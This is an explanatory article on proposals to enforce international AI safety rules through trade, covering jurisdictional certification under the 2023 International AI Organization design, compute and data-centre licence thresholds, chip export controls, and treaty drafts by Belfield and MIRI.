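# Import restrictions and international certification as a way to enforce rules on AI

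## Why a certificate might be enforced through trade

No world authority can enforce common safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI), but governments that want such rules could enforce them through trade. An authorised body examines a product, firm or country and certifies it if it meets an agreed standard. States in the scheme then buy AI products only from certified sources, an arrangement known as conditional market access. They may also refuse to sell AI chips to countries without a certificate. As of December 2026, no such scheme exists for AI. Older ones exist for aircraft, ships and banks, and several governments already restrict trade in AI chips, models or products on their own authority.

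One argument for common rules is that AI risks cross borders. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) concentrates on frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models capable enough to endanger public safety. A thief can copy such a model in one country and a criminal can use it in another, so a strict national law only partly protects that country's citizens. A government also has a reason to relax its rules if it expects this to help its AI firms, and its rivals then have a reason to follow. An agreement without penalties does not reduce that incentive.

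### What crosses the border

AI moves between countries in at least five forms, and a customs officer can see only some of them.

Chips are the easiest case. Training and running large models takes computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. American firms design most of these chips and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most of them, as Kushe and Mugdha (2025) describe in *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet*. The chips are physical goods shipped with customs declarations, and the trade is now very large. Semiconductors, servers and similar goods made up 47% of the growth in world goods trade in the first half of 2026, and trade in them rose 67% on the year before, according to World Trade Organization (WTO) figures that Keaten reported in *WTO raises merchandise trade growth forecast to 3.9%* (2026). The WTO's category is wider than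 AI chips, though, and includes telecommunications equipment and about 100 other product lines, according to PYMNTS's *WTO Says AI-Related Goods Drove 43% of Global Trade Growth*. A customs declaration also records only that a server has arrived, not who will use it or whether the buyer will pass it on to someone the seller's government had refused, which is known as diversion.

A firm can also use chips without importing them, by renting computing time in a data centre abroad. This remote access involves no shipment through a port, so the customs service does not know who the customer is, though the company that runs the data centre may.

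Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are even harder to control, because whoever holds a copy can run the model. Trager and colleagues point out that anyone can copy the files exactly and move them over the internet or on an ordinary storage device. Running a model takes far less compute than creating one, so many more people could use a stolen copy than could have built the original. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and such an open-weight model has no importer on whom a government could serve an order. Much of the interest in hardware comes from the fact that chips, unlike files, are what economists call rivalrous, meaning that if one firm has a chip, another firm can't have it too.

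Most people use foreign AI in a fourth form, the online service. A user in one country types a question and a data centre in another returns the answer, leaving no trace but network traffic and perhaps a card payment. A government can still act against the provider, its local office or its payments, but it would do so through a regulator rather than through customs. The WTO's figures on goods trade exclude services. Yet its simulations of AI's effect on trade up to 2040, summarised by the Washington trade association WITA, show the largest growth in services that firms can deliver digitally. If they are right, a larger share of the trade will bypass customs.

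The last category is goods that contain AI or were made with its help. An importing state can demand documents about a car's driving software before the car goes on sale, but a medicine that a chemist found with an AI model looks like any other medicine. Trager and colleagues propose that states bar goods "whose supply chains embody AI" from uncertified jurisdictions. Read literally, this would cover even a shirt whose maker used a chatbot to plan factory shifts, so a workable ban would need to cover fewer goods.

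An AI certificate enforced through trade would probably also need a paper trail. The timber trade has one because buyers can't tell by looking at a plank whether it came from a well-managed forest or a plundered one. Under the rules of the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), a private body that sets standards for forestry, certified wood passes only between certified companies, and records follow it from the forest to the shop. Trager and colleagues see the same difficulty with digital products, and mention techniques for marking ownership and detecting tampering. But a mark on a file does not prove that nobody used an uncertified model earlier in the supply chain.

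### Setting the rule, checking it and punishing a breach

Any scheme of this kind involves setting a standard, checking compliance, and imposing penalties. Usually, no single organisation does all three.

In shipping, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a United Nations agency, sets standards and audits its member states against them, but it has no power to punish anyone. Instead, other states can refuse entry to a non-compliant state's ships or detain them in port. Ships from compliant states also face costly inspections and delays if they use the non-compliant state's ports, which gives its trading partners a reason to complain. In forestry, private organisations run the system. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) writes the standard, more than forty organisations audit forests and firms against it, and another body audits the auditors. Customers who care where their wood comes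 from reward certified producers by paying a higher price.

A large part of the appeal of trade as a penalty is that each state can apply it at its own border, under its own law. A port authority can turn a ship away without the approval of the UN Security Council. By contrast, when the International Atomic Energy Agency finds a nuclear violation, it can refer the case to the Security Council, where the great powers have to agree on a response even though their interests diverge. Trager and colleagues describe this process as contentious and slow.

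The second design question is what the certificate covers. A product certificate would state that a particular model passed particular tests. It would go out of date quickly, because developers update their models and other firms build systems on top of them that can do things the original could not. A certificate for a firm would cover its organisation and practices, including its security, its record-keeping and how it decides on releases. It would stay current for longer, but an importer would learn less from it about the model being imported.

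In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021) reviewed existing programmes and proposals and found that they concentrated on systems, individuals and organisations. They warned of two common ways certification can fail. Holders may display the certificate without doing what it requires, or the programme may miss its goals even when holders comply. Because the technology keeps changing, they advised designers to emphasise criteria that will stay useful, such as ethics training for developers, and to update the technical criteria over time.

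In jurisdictional certification, an examiner checks whether a country has adopted the agreed rules in law and whether its regulators can enforce them. The 2023 proposal for an International AI Organization (IAIO) takes this approach. Examining fewer than two hundred countries is more practical than examining a changing set of firms and models. Because the home regulator deals with the firms, foreign inspectors also have less opportunity to learn trade secrets. Trager and colleagues give a reason for concern about such leaks, noting that some states are believed to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency to acquire technology.

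Because certificates cover countries rather than individual developers, import restrictions shut out every developer in an uncertified country, including the careful ones. They also let a reckless developer in a certified country keep its foreign customers until its own regulator acts. The system therefore depends on how well each country enforces its rules, which is harder to judge from outside than the text of its laws.

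### Two levers, and a reason not to pull them

An import ban works by putting pressure on producers. A company that earns much of its money abroad cannot easily ignore the loss of those customers, so it will press its own government to obtain the certificate. How hard it presses depends on the size of the closed market compared with the rest of its sales. The ban puts no pressure on a firm that sells only at home or a state laboratory that sells nothing. It can prevent a dangerous model from being built or misused only by making the model less profitable.

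An export ban works on states that need foreign inputs. A government without a chip industry must buy chips abroad, and if every supplier requires a certificate, it has to earn one or go without chips. An export ban also takes effect earlier than an import ban, before anyone trains the model. It can affect countries that an import ban would miss because they have no AI products to sell.

Export controls on chips work only if the suppliers cooperate. States already run four supplier groups, which cover missile technology, nuclear supplies, chemical and biological materials, and conventional arms with related technology. Members share information about sensitive sales and follow a "no undercut" policy, so that a buyer refused by one member cannot simply turn to another. Such cooperation seems easier for AI because few places make the chips. The controls could become less effective if the target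 learns to make its own chips, or if better algorithms let developers do more with old ones. Trager and colleagues leave open how far future advances will depend on the newest hardware.

Some evidence suggests that trade penalties help. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and co-authors, which found that most international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects and that those with a trade component did much better. But states choose which treaties include trade measures. They may include them mainly where they already agree, in which case their prior agreement would explain part of the better results.

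Punishment also costs the state that carries it out, which creates a free-rider problem: each state benefits from enforcement but would prefer that others do it. Suppose ten states promise to bar AI products from any country that stops testing its frontier models, and a large exporter stops. A ban costs the state that imposes it 3 units, because its businesses must pay more for software. Each ban also adds pressure on the exporter, which is worth 1 unit of safety to each of the ten states. A state that acts alone therefore loses 2. If all ten act, each gains 10 and pays 3, for a net gain of 7. But if nine act and the tenth keeps buying, the tenth gains 9 and pays nothing. Every state therefore has a reason not to impose a ban, and if none does, all are worse off than if they had all acted. The same problem arises whenever a ban costs the state that imposes it more than that state's own share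 of the benefit, but less than the benefit to the whole group.

Real states differ more than the ten in the example. A state with a very large market may gain enough from its own ban to act alone. A state whose firms compete with the exporter may welcome an excuse to block its products, and Trager and colleagues expect companies under strict rules to lobby for the same rules abroad. These incentives could make more states willing to enforce the ban, but they could also turn a safety rule into protection for local industry. That risk is one reason it matters whether world trade law would allow the ban.

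### The international bodies that exist

By December 2026 several international bodies deal with AI, and together they cover parts of the first two jobs. Two of them belong to the UN, including the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel first met on 3 March 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), and released a preliminary report on 1 July. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes the purpose as giving governments a shared base of evidence, and the panel does not write rules.

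The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created alongside the panel, is a forum for governments and other interested parties. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). The chairs acknowledged in their summary that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. The chairs of the second session, in New York in May 2027, have the task of finding common understandings on priority areas. *Dialogue as Governance* found one common theme in the national statements that might yield commitments, which was universal access to AI technology. A plan to withhold chips from uncertified countries would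 conflict with that aim unless certification were cheap to obtain and gave countries access.

A network of national AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, including the United States and the United Kingdom, works on methods for testing AI models. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and dropped the word "safety" from its name in December 2025. Its members have jointly tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, as Australia's Department of Industry describes in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The network met in Seoul in July 2026 as it completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents this guidance as a way to make test results comparable. A certifying body would need comparable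 results, but the guidance itself does not lead to a certificate.

China is not in that network. It has sponsored a separate body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists the organisation's priorities as training and capacity building, matching the supply of AI with demand, and support for the UN. RCC, an association of communications authorities from former Soviet states, also lists harmonising technical standards among the organisation's functions. In November China became the first member to approve the agreement, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) says the organisation is still preparing to become fully operational. Of the 37 members on SESEC's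 list, only Kenya also belongs to the network of institutes.

The closest thing to an international AI certificate is certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage their AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose voting members are national standards bodies, published it with the International Electrotechnical Commission in December 2023. Independent auditors certify firms against the standard. The certificate does not cover countries or the safety of particular models, and the standard does not require governments to refuse products from firms without one.

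None of these bodies certifies states or AI models in a way that affects trade. Trade agreements do not do so either. Kushe and Mugdha cite a WTO count from October 2025 in which only 2 per cent of regional trade and digital economy agreements had any explicit provision on AI, and most of those provisions require only best efforts from the parties.

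## The 2023 proposal for an International AI Organization

In September 2023, Trager and eleven colleagues published a detailed design for enforcing AI rules through trade. Most of the twelve worked at universities and research institutes, and two worked at Microsoft. They proposed that a group of states found an International AI Organization (IAIO) to set minimum rules for frontier AI and certify the countries that meet them. Member states would use their own trade laws to penalize countries that don't. The authors present this as one approach among several and leave many parts of it optional.

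The proposal covers only civilian AI, which it defines as everything except systems that a state builds under its direct authority for purposes such as defence or intelligence. It excludes those systems for practical reasons, since companies build most of the leading models and arms control is slow and often fails. It also predicts that civilian rules will become an informal benchmark for military systems. But a government could keep a risky project away from the auditors by placing it under its defence ministry, and the certificate would not cover it.

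### From an agreed standard to a closed border

The authors assume that the leading AI states will have begun to license AI development and hold developers liable for harm before the IAIO is set up. These states would share their methods with countries that have no AI regulator and lend them experts. A group of aligned states would then set up the IAIO, which would work with national regulators on standards for data centres, AI firms and the way governments supervise both.

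An IAIO audit of a country would cover its statutes and its capacity to enforce them. Suppose a country copies the international standard word for word into a law requiring a licence for every large training run, but its regulator has four staff and has never refused an application. The country should fail the audit on capacity even though its statutes would pass. To judge capacity, Trager and colleagues suggest checking whether the regulator achieves a defined set of outcomes, as examiners already do when they assess countries' controls on money laundering. They leave the outcomes to be worked out.

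Member states then act on the result through national law. For imports, they would allow the sale of relevant AI products only if the supply chain involved no uncertified country. The proposal also includes a looser version, which requires only that any AI used to develop a product was trained in a certified country. If one firm trains a model in a certified country and another adapts it in an uncertified one, the product passes the looser test but fails the stricter one. Both versions require tracing the AI through the supply chain.

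Members would also refuse to export chips, models and other AI inputs to uncertified countries. According to the proposal, a certificate would probably be necessary for receiving these exports but not sufficient, because governments already restrict chip sales for other reasons. This weakens the incentive to get certified. A country that the United States regards as a military rival could pass the audit and earn the right to sell its AI products abroad, but still get no American chips.

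*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) points out that none of this needs a treaty. Each government would pass its own trade rules, which would refer to the IAIO's decisions. An appendix to the 2023 report argues that world trade law would permit this.

### The licences and their thresholds

Trager and colleagues leave governments some freedom over how to meet the standard, but they sketch one version built on three kinds of licence.

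A developer would need a licence for any frontier model that took more than a set amount of computation to train, for example 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. Before training began, the developer would tell its regulator what data, methods and hardware it planned to use, and either the developer or an outside party would assess the risks. The regulator would need the technical means to check that the training ran on the declared hardware. It would also control access to the finished model, including how the weights are protected from copying.

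A firm that trains models with large amounts of compute would also need a licence for itself. The licence would depend on the firm's security and record of compliance. Operators of data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 specialised chips, would need a licence too. They could not rent computing time to unlicensed firms or for unlicensed projects, and they would have to account for every chip they bought and report customers who were training frontier models. The reporting duty matters when foreign customers use the chips remotely, because the operator is the one company that knows who those customers are.

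The proposal offered both numbers as examples and said that the first would need adjusting over time. By 2026 it looked low. *Thomson* (2026) estimates that training Thomson-1.0-Large, a model released that year, took about 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, nearly half the suggested limit. That is far below the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at which the European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports that several other national regimes had settled by 2025 on thresholds around 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

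The compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months for a decade, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). At that rate, it would double six and a half times from September 2023 to December 2026, growing roughly 90-fold. A threshold that kept pace would now stand near 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, close to the figure those regimes chose. The largest planned data centres, which would draw 1 to 5 gigawatts, could support training runs of 10<sup>28</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, according to *AI Sovereignty* (2026). That is at least ten thousand times the 2023 threshold.

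Raising the threshold to keep pace with the most advanced models, though, lets some dangerous models fall below it. Better algorithms let developers get the same abilities from less computation, so a dangerous model that takes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train one year may take only a fraction of that a few years later. But if regulators leave the threshold where it is, they have to process licences for a growing number of ordinary models.

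The data-centre threshold, by contrast, has become looser because chips have become faster. Training Thomson-1.0-Large took about 88,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's B200. At the same speed per chip, 1,000 B200s would perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about eight days. An operator with 990 of them would need no licence, but could host the training of a model that does need one in little more than a week, without having to report it. Trager and colleagues saw part of this problem. They suggested that defining data centres by total computing speed might be better than defining them by number of chips, and warned that developers could split a training run between several small sites.

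Small sites are also hard to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The 2023 threshold is a tenth of that size. A national regulator can also check sources such as building permits and electricity records, but an IAIO auditor who suspected the regulator of ignoring a site would have much less information.

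The proposed international register of AI chips would help here. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it feasible to track new chips from the factory because so few firms make them. The millions of chips already sold without such tracking are harder to trace.

### When a country loses its certificate

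Trager and colleagues describe two levels of enforcement, which Harack labels basic and strong. In the basic form, each member decides whether to restrict trade with uncertified countries. In the strong form, after some lead time, a country must write the trade restrictions into law before it can be certified.

Firms in a hypothetical country, V, sell a popular language model abroad and train it on imported chips. V's parliament cuts the AI regulator's budget, licence reviews stop, and the IAIO withdraws V's certificate. V trades with three certified countries, A, B and C, and with one country that never joined the IAIO. A is a large market that restricts both imports and chip exports, B makes chips, and firms in C build accounting software on V's model. In the basic form of the example, B and C have passed no restrictions.

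| Trading partner | Basic form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|
| A, a large market | Must bar V's model and products built on it, and stop chip sales to V, under its own law | The same |
| B, a chip maker | May go on selling chips to V | Must stop selling chips to V |
| C, which builds on V's model | May go on using the model, but cannot sell the resulting software in A | Must bar the model at home as well |
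| D, never certified | May trade with V | May trade with V |

Under the basic form, V loses its sales in A but keeps its chip supply and its customers in C. Firms in C that sell software containing V's model in A must either remove the model from all their software or keep a separate version for A. If A is large enough, many will drop the model, so even the basic form can affect firms in countries that have not adopted it.

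Under the strong form, V loses all three certified partners, and B and C have no decision to make because their laws already contain the restrictions. If B's chip makers then complain and its government suspends the export ban, B breaks a condition of its own certificate. The IAIO should withdraw that certificate, and A and C would then have to treat B as they treat V.

The proposed import rule covers AI products, so A could go on buying B's chips. But the proposal's conclusion describes a broader rule, under which members trade in AI goods or their precursors only with certified states. If the broader rule applied, A would have to give up the chips its own AI industry runs on. Trade restrictions are therefore very hard to use against a country that supplies something the others cannot replace.

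Descriptions of the proposal have not always distinguished the two forms. The full report offers the strong form as an option. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, says that a commitment to ban imports would be one of the standards, which amounts to the strong form for imports. It adds that a ban on chip exports could be another standard. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes the trade restrictions simply as a requirement for certification.

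### Enforcement by default, and how it could unravel

The strong form addresses the free-rider problem. In the earlier example of ten states, a state gained 7 units by joining the other nine in a ban and 9 by staying out. Under the strong form, a state that stays out also loses its certificate, and therefore its AI trade with the other nine. If that trade is worth more than 2 units, the state does better by imposing the ban.

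The proposal also shifts the political work from governments that want enforcement to those that want to avoid it. Normally, a government that wants to punish a rule-breaker has to build a coalition and pass new measures while importers lobby against them. Under the proposal, the measures are already law in every member state. A government that wants to spare the rule-breaker must persuade the other members to change the standard, or break the rules alone and accept the penalty. As Trager and colleagues put it, avoiding enforcement becomes the collective-action problem.

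All of this assumes that the IAIO will withdraw certificates. If it does, every member has to give up trade with the country that loses its certificate, so every member has a reason to lobby for a lenient verdict. The strong form makes the penalty more certain once the auditors have failed a country, but it may also make them less willing to fail one. According to the proposal, launching the strong form takes more political will, and the same is probably true of each later decision to withdraw a certificate.

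They also warn that if a key state left, its departure could set off a cascade. Suppose one member accounts for 50 per cent of the members' demand for AI products, and four others for 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent. The largest stops enforcing the rules and loses its certificate. If the country with 20 per cent stays, it can sell to the three remaining members, which make up 30 per cent of demand. If it leaves, it can sell to the largest market, which makes up 50 per cent. On sales alone it should leave. The country with 15 per cent would then have an even stronger reason to follow, since the remaining members would make up 15 per cent of demand and the countries outside 70 per cent.

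If the country with 10 per cent had left instead, no others would have followed, because each would have lost far more by leaving than it gained. The example ignores the value of safety and the supply of chips, either of which could hold the group together for longer. But if a chip supplier left, the group could break up even if that country's home market were small.

Members facing such an exit could also save the organisation by dropping the trade condition and letting each member decide for itself whether to trade with the large market. Trager and colleagues expect a similar outcome, in which the strong form would fall back to the basic one if the scheme survived at all. They note that requiring enforcement in domestic law has worked well in some parts of maritime regulation. But shipping may be an easier case, since no country dominates it as the United States dominates the design of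 AI chips.

### Rival powers and the question of who runs it

The five permanent members of the UN Security Council broadly agreed on keeping nuclear weapons from other states, and they have similar interests in safe aviation. Trager and colleagues see less common ground on AI, where a monitoring body could reveal what a rival's best firms can do. They do mention some shared interests, including preventing global catastrophes and keeping small groups from getting dangerous models.

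Because of this rivalry, they doubt that the IAIO should belong to the UN. It could instead be an independent non-profit or a partnership between governments and private bodies, like the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. They call it an independent non-profit in a list of the design's main elements, but leave the choice open in their discussion. A private body could start sooner and revise its standards faster, while a UN body would have more legitimacy, especially with states that fear exclusion.

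The proposal's model for the private route is the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit that manages the internet's domain names. Critics, many of them governments, say that no legitimate body oversees it, but it does its job well. The comparison is imperfect because anyone who wants a working web address depends on ICANN's system, whereas the IAIO would control nothing that a country needs. Its decisions would matter only because governments had written them into trade law, and a parliament may hesitate to let a private board decide which countries its importers can buy from.

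Trager and colleagues base one option for the board on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose outgoing board picks the ten members most advanced in atomic technology and guarantees them seats. A similar rule for AI would let the guaranteed members change as other countries caught up. Other options are to weight votes by the size of each economy, or to decide by consensus, which in practice favours powerful states. Trager and colleagues also want seats for technical experts, civil society and states without frontier firms.

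Reserved seats would probably persuade the United States and China to take part, since neither is likely to accept rules it didn't help write. But the seats would also put the countries with the most to lose from a strict audit on the board that oversees the auditors. Consensus voting would make this worse, because any one of these countries could then block a decision.

A small club of aligned countries would avoid some of these difficulties. Its members could agree faster, share more information, and trust one another's judgement where they could not share it. The authors worry that outsiders would see the club's standards as illegitimate and ignore them. They suggest starting with a few states and expanding, and they think the prospect of a club might push a wider group towards agreement. They also allow for combining a global minimum standard with stricter rules among allies.

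How well a club works depends on who is in it. A club with the main chip suppliers and several large markets could put real pressure on outsiders. If it left out a country with a big home market and its own chip industry, that country could do without the certificate, and the club's members would face stricter rules than their main competitor. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group to which Trager and Harack belong, argues that countries may refuse to bind their own companies unless they can see that their rivals are doing the same. So far, China's new AI organisation and the network of testing institutes that includes the United States look more like separate clubs than a common body.

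### Trade secrets and weak regulators

The 2023 proposal leaves oversight of firms to their home regulators because properly testing a frontier model may require seeing how its developer trained it.

This protects secrets but gives other countries less information. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call the arrangement indirect verification and contrast it with direct inspection by another state or an international body. They expect the countries doing the checking to prefer direct inspection, because the information is more reliable, and the countries being checked to prefer indirect verification. They don't endorse either approach. The difference is serious for a scheme with trade penalties, because under indirect verification a government would have to cut off a trading partner based on an audit that never examined a model.

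Some secrets could still leak through the standards themselves. Suppose a firm finds a method that trains models with a tenth of the usual computation. The IAIO's threshold would then be ten times too high for anyone who has the method, but the firm's government could not explain why the threshold should fall without revealing that the method exists. Trager and colleagues point out that a regulator can estimate efficiency from a model's compute and test scores without knowing the algorithm. They also suggest copying the IAEA, which began to consider evidence from national intelligence services after the discovery of secret nuclear sites in Iraq. The IAEA let only a few staff see this evidence, made them sign non-disclosure agreements and punished leaks. As a last resort, a state could recommend a standard without giving its reasons. Trager and colleagues admit that this would be less persuasive,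 and that their remedies would not fully solve the problem.

In one technical scheme from Harack and colleagues, a country and its inspectors jointly check every machine in a data centre on neutral ground. Software that both sides have read then tests the country's models there and reports only whether they comply, so neither side sees the other's secrets. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not yet verify rules on computation in data centres, but could within about five years of serious effort. The neutral data centre still has security problems for which nobody has published a robust solution. Solving them would remove much of the case for leaving inspection to the home regulator.

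Poorer countries face the opposite difficulty, as they may have no regulator to audit. The IAIO would offer to monitor firms in these countries directly if their governments asked. This would save them the cost of building their own technical agencies, and their trading partners might trust the results more. In support, Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared his agency to a lift inspector, since a sign saying that the owner had inspected the lift would be less credible. The same reasoning counts against the main design, in which the countries with the most powerful models inspect their own firms.

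The service would also create a conflict of interest. The IAIO would monitor a country's firms and then certify the country partly on the quality of that monitoring. The authors suggest that such countries might be cheaper to certify, which is true, but the savings would come from the organisation checking its own work. A separate team of auditors would reduce the problem.

Outside monitoring would also not give countries the enforcement power that many of them lack. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that eleven of the twenty, none of them poor, had a body that evaluates AI, and that only one of these bodies, the European AI Office, could act on what it found. It also counted 39 absolute bans on particular uses or kinds of AI, 27 of which specified no means of detecting a breach. Under the IAIO's plan, the home state would still have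 to impose the penalties, which most of these evaluators cannot do. A large part of the world would at first fail an honest audit of capacity, including many allies that the founders would want as members. The founders would then have to allow a long transition or accept promises in place of capacity.

### Criticism, later work and governments

The 2025 paper on an IAEA for AI compares the IAIO with an inspectorate that would monitor individual firms and data centres. It treats the two as ends of a spectrum, since each could take on some of the other's work. But it notes that the bodies on which Trager and colleagues modelled the IAIO, in aviation, shipping and finance, are not backed by a non-proliferation regime, while the IAEA has the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If the IAIO wanted to keep chips from uncertified states, it could copy little from those bodies. The closest thing to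 a precedent is the four supplier groups for weapons technology, which the authors cite for this purpose.

Other critics doubt that the time is right. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports that some researchers think neither new agreements nor new institutions are feasible soon, and that states will for now get no further than declarations and non-binding norms. Events so far support this view. Trager and colleagues wanted a global summit to set milestones for the new regime, and wanted governments to agree on its structure within six months. Summits followed at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris, but governments have not created an IAIO. Calls for a dedicated organisation continue, and Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, has published a case for one that would harmonise safety standards and coordinate their enforcement.

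A rival approach would certify firms or products instead of countries, with each country accepting the others' certificates. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues for this and notes that national accreditation bodies already recognise one another's work through international networks, although these do not yet cover AI. This approach would avoid the diplomatic difficulty of declaring a government incompetent. Without a trade rule behind it, however, it depends on buyers caring about certification. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which favours independent certification, concedes that they may not care enough to change what developers do.

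Later work by the same researchers has moved towards the problems that the 2023 report left open. *What should be internationalised in AI governance?*, which their Oxford group published in November 2024, examines which of nine policy areas need international rules. The 2025 report by Harack and colleagues then addressed verification. Koopmanschap and Barten include that report among the eight proposals whose enforcement they compare, but not the IAIO, because they left out papers that mainly discuss institutions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's research page, *International AI Governance*, now describes the 2023 report as "a potential approach" and lists verification and the sharing of AI's benefits as the group's current work.

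No government is known to have adopted the proposal. The closest official idea came from France, where Anne Bouverot, who led preparations for the Paris summit, called for a World AI Organization to define binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them. Her idea did not include certificates for countries or a trade penalty.

Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024), including Trager, recommended something close to the IAIO's logic for British law in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*. The law would rely on assurances from foreign regulators where these were credible and keep emergency powers in case they failed. They added that no single state could build the international system this requires. The British government has been cautious even about first steps. In September 2026 it declined to back a private member's bill to ban the development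 of superintelligent AI, which the bill's sponsor intended as a start towards international rules, but it was still exploring narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

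## Treaty proposals that reserve AI chips for states under inspection

In the 2023 proposal, a ban on chip exports is one of two penalties for a country without a certificate. Two later designs rely much more heavily on such a ban, and both model it on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The NPT bars its members from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to states that don't comply with the IAEA's inspection rules.

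The two designs have different purposes. Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge wants states to keep developing frontier AI, but under common safety rules. He proposed a Secure Chips Agreement for this in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (September 2024). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, wants states to stop developing it. Its staff expect that superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would probably kill everyone if built with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid building superintelligence until someone knows how to make it safe, which might take decades.

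### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield's plan would create an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. The agency would write safety standards for frontier AI, check whether states meet them, and help states gain access to the technology. Under the plan's Secure Chips Agreement, members could not export large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips to a state unless monitoring had shown that it complied with the agency's standards. Members would also have to apply the standards at home and keep track of their own chips. They could reconsider a refusal if the state later complied.

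The standards would apply to training runs above roughly 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Belfield expects this threshold to rise so that it covers only a few systems. Developers would eventually have to assess the risks before training, protect the model from theft and let independent testers examine it before release. The chip controls would also be narrow, since state-of-the-art AI chips make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and about 1 in 400,000 of all chips. Belfield does not say how many of these chips count as a large quantity.

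Belfield would begin with a registry of leading chips, which could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. He would then add a record of who holds each chip, with random audits, followed by features in the chips that could reveal their location or shut them down. Members would withhold chips from states outside the agency's system only in the fourth and last phase. The earlier phases would serve existing American export controls just as well, so a government could complete them and never offer other countries a way to qualify.

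Belfield expects chip-producing states to take part because they would not want to supply a "compute haven", a country that attracts AI developers with lax rules. A government that has put its own AI firms under strict rules has little reason to supply chips to a country that undercuts them. The argument is weaker for a place like Taiwan, which makes most of the leading chips but trains few of the leading models, and which could profit from selling to a compute haven.

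### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues drafted fifteen treaty articles with commentary, though they say they are not well versed in international law and offer the text as an illustration. Article I allows only members to own or operate AI chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Article VI applies this restriction to sales.

| Goods | Sale to a member | Sale to a non-member |
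|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Normally approved, and tracked | Normally refused |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Needs the consent of every state on the Executive Council | Normally refused |
| Other advanced chips, and equipment for making them | Unrestricted | Only with authorisation and tracking |

The draft is stricter about equipment because AI chips last only a few years, while a factory can keep producing them for much longer. Under looser rules, a state could join, build a chip industry and leave. The last row covers every chip made on a 28-nanometre or finer process, including the processors in ordinary phones. A state that refused to join would therefore risk far more than under Belfield's plan.

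The draft would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the same threshold at which the 2023 proposal would have required a licence. Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10<sup>24</sup> limit. States could keep using those models but could not use more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train them further.

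To enforce these limits, the treaty would require members to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into facilities that inspectors can monitor within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of these chips would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, so training on a cluster small enough to avoid monitoring would be slow.

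Under Belfield's plan, members could still buy the best chips and train the most powerful models. MIRI's draft offers less, letting members own chips and run existing models under inspection. MIRI suggests adding access to the coalition's computing clusters and technical help for poorer countries. Members could also hold chips without fear of the "protective actions" that Article XII allows against any state on course to develop superintelligence. These range from cyberattacks to the seizure or bombing of AI hardware.

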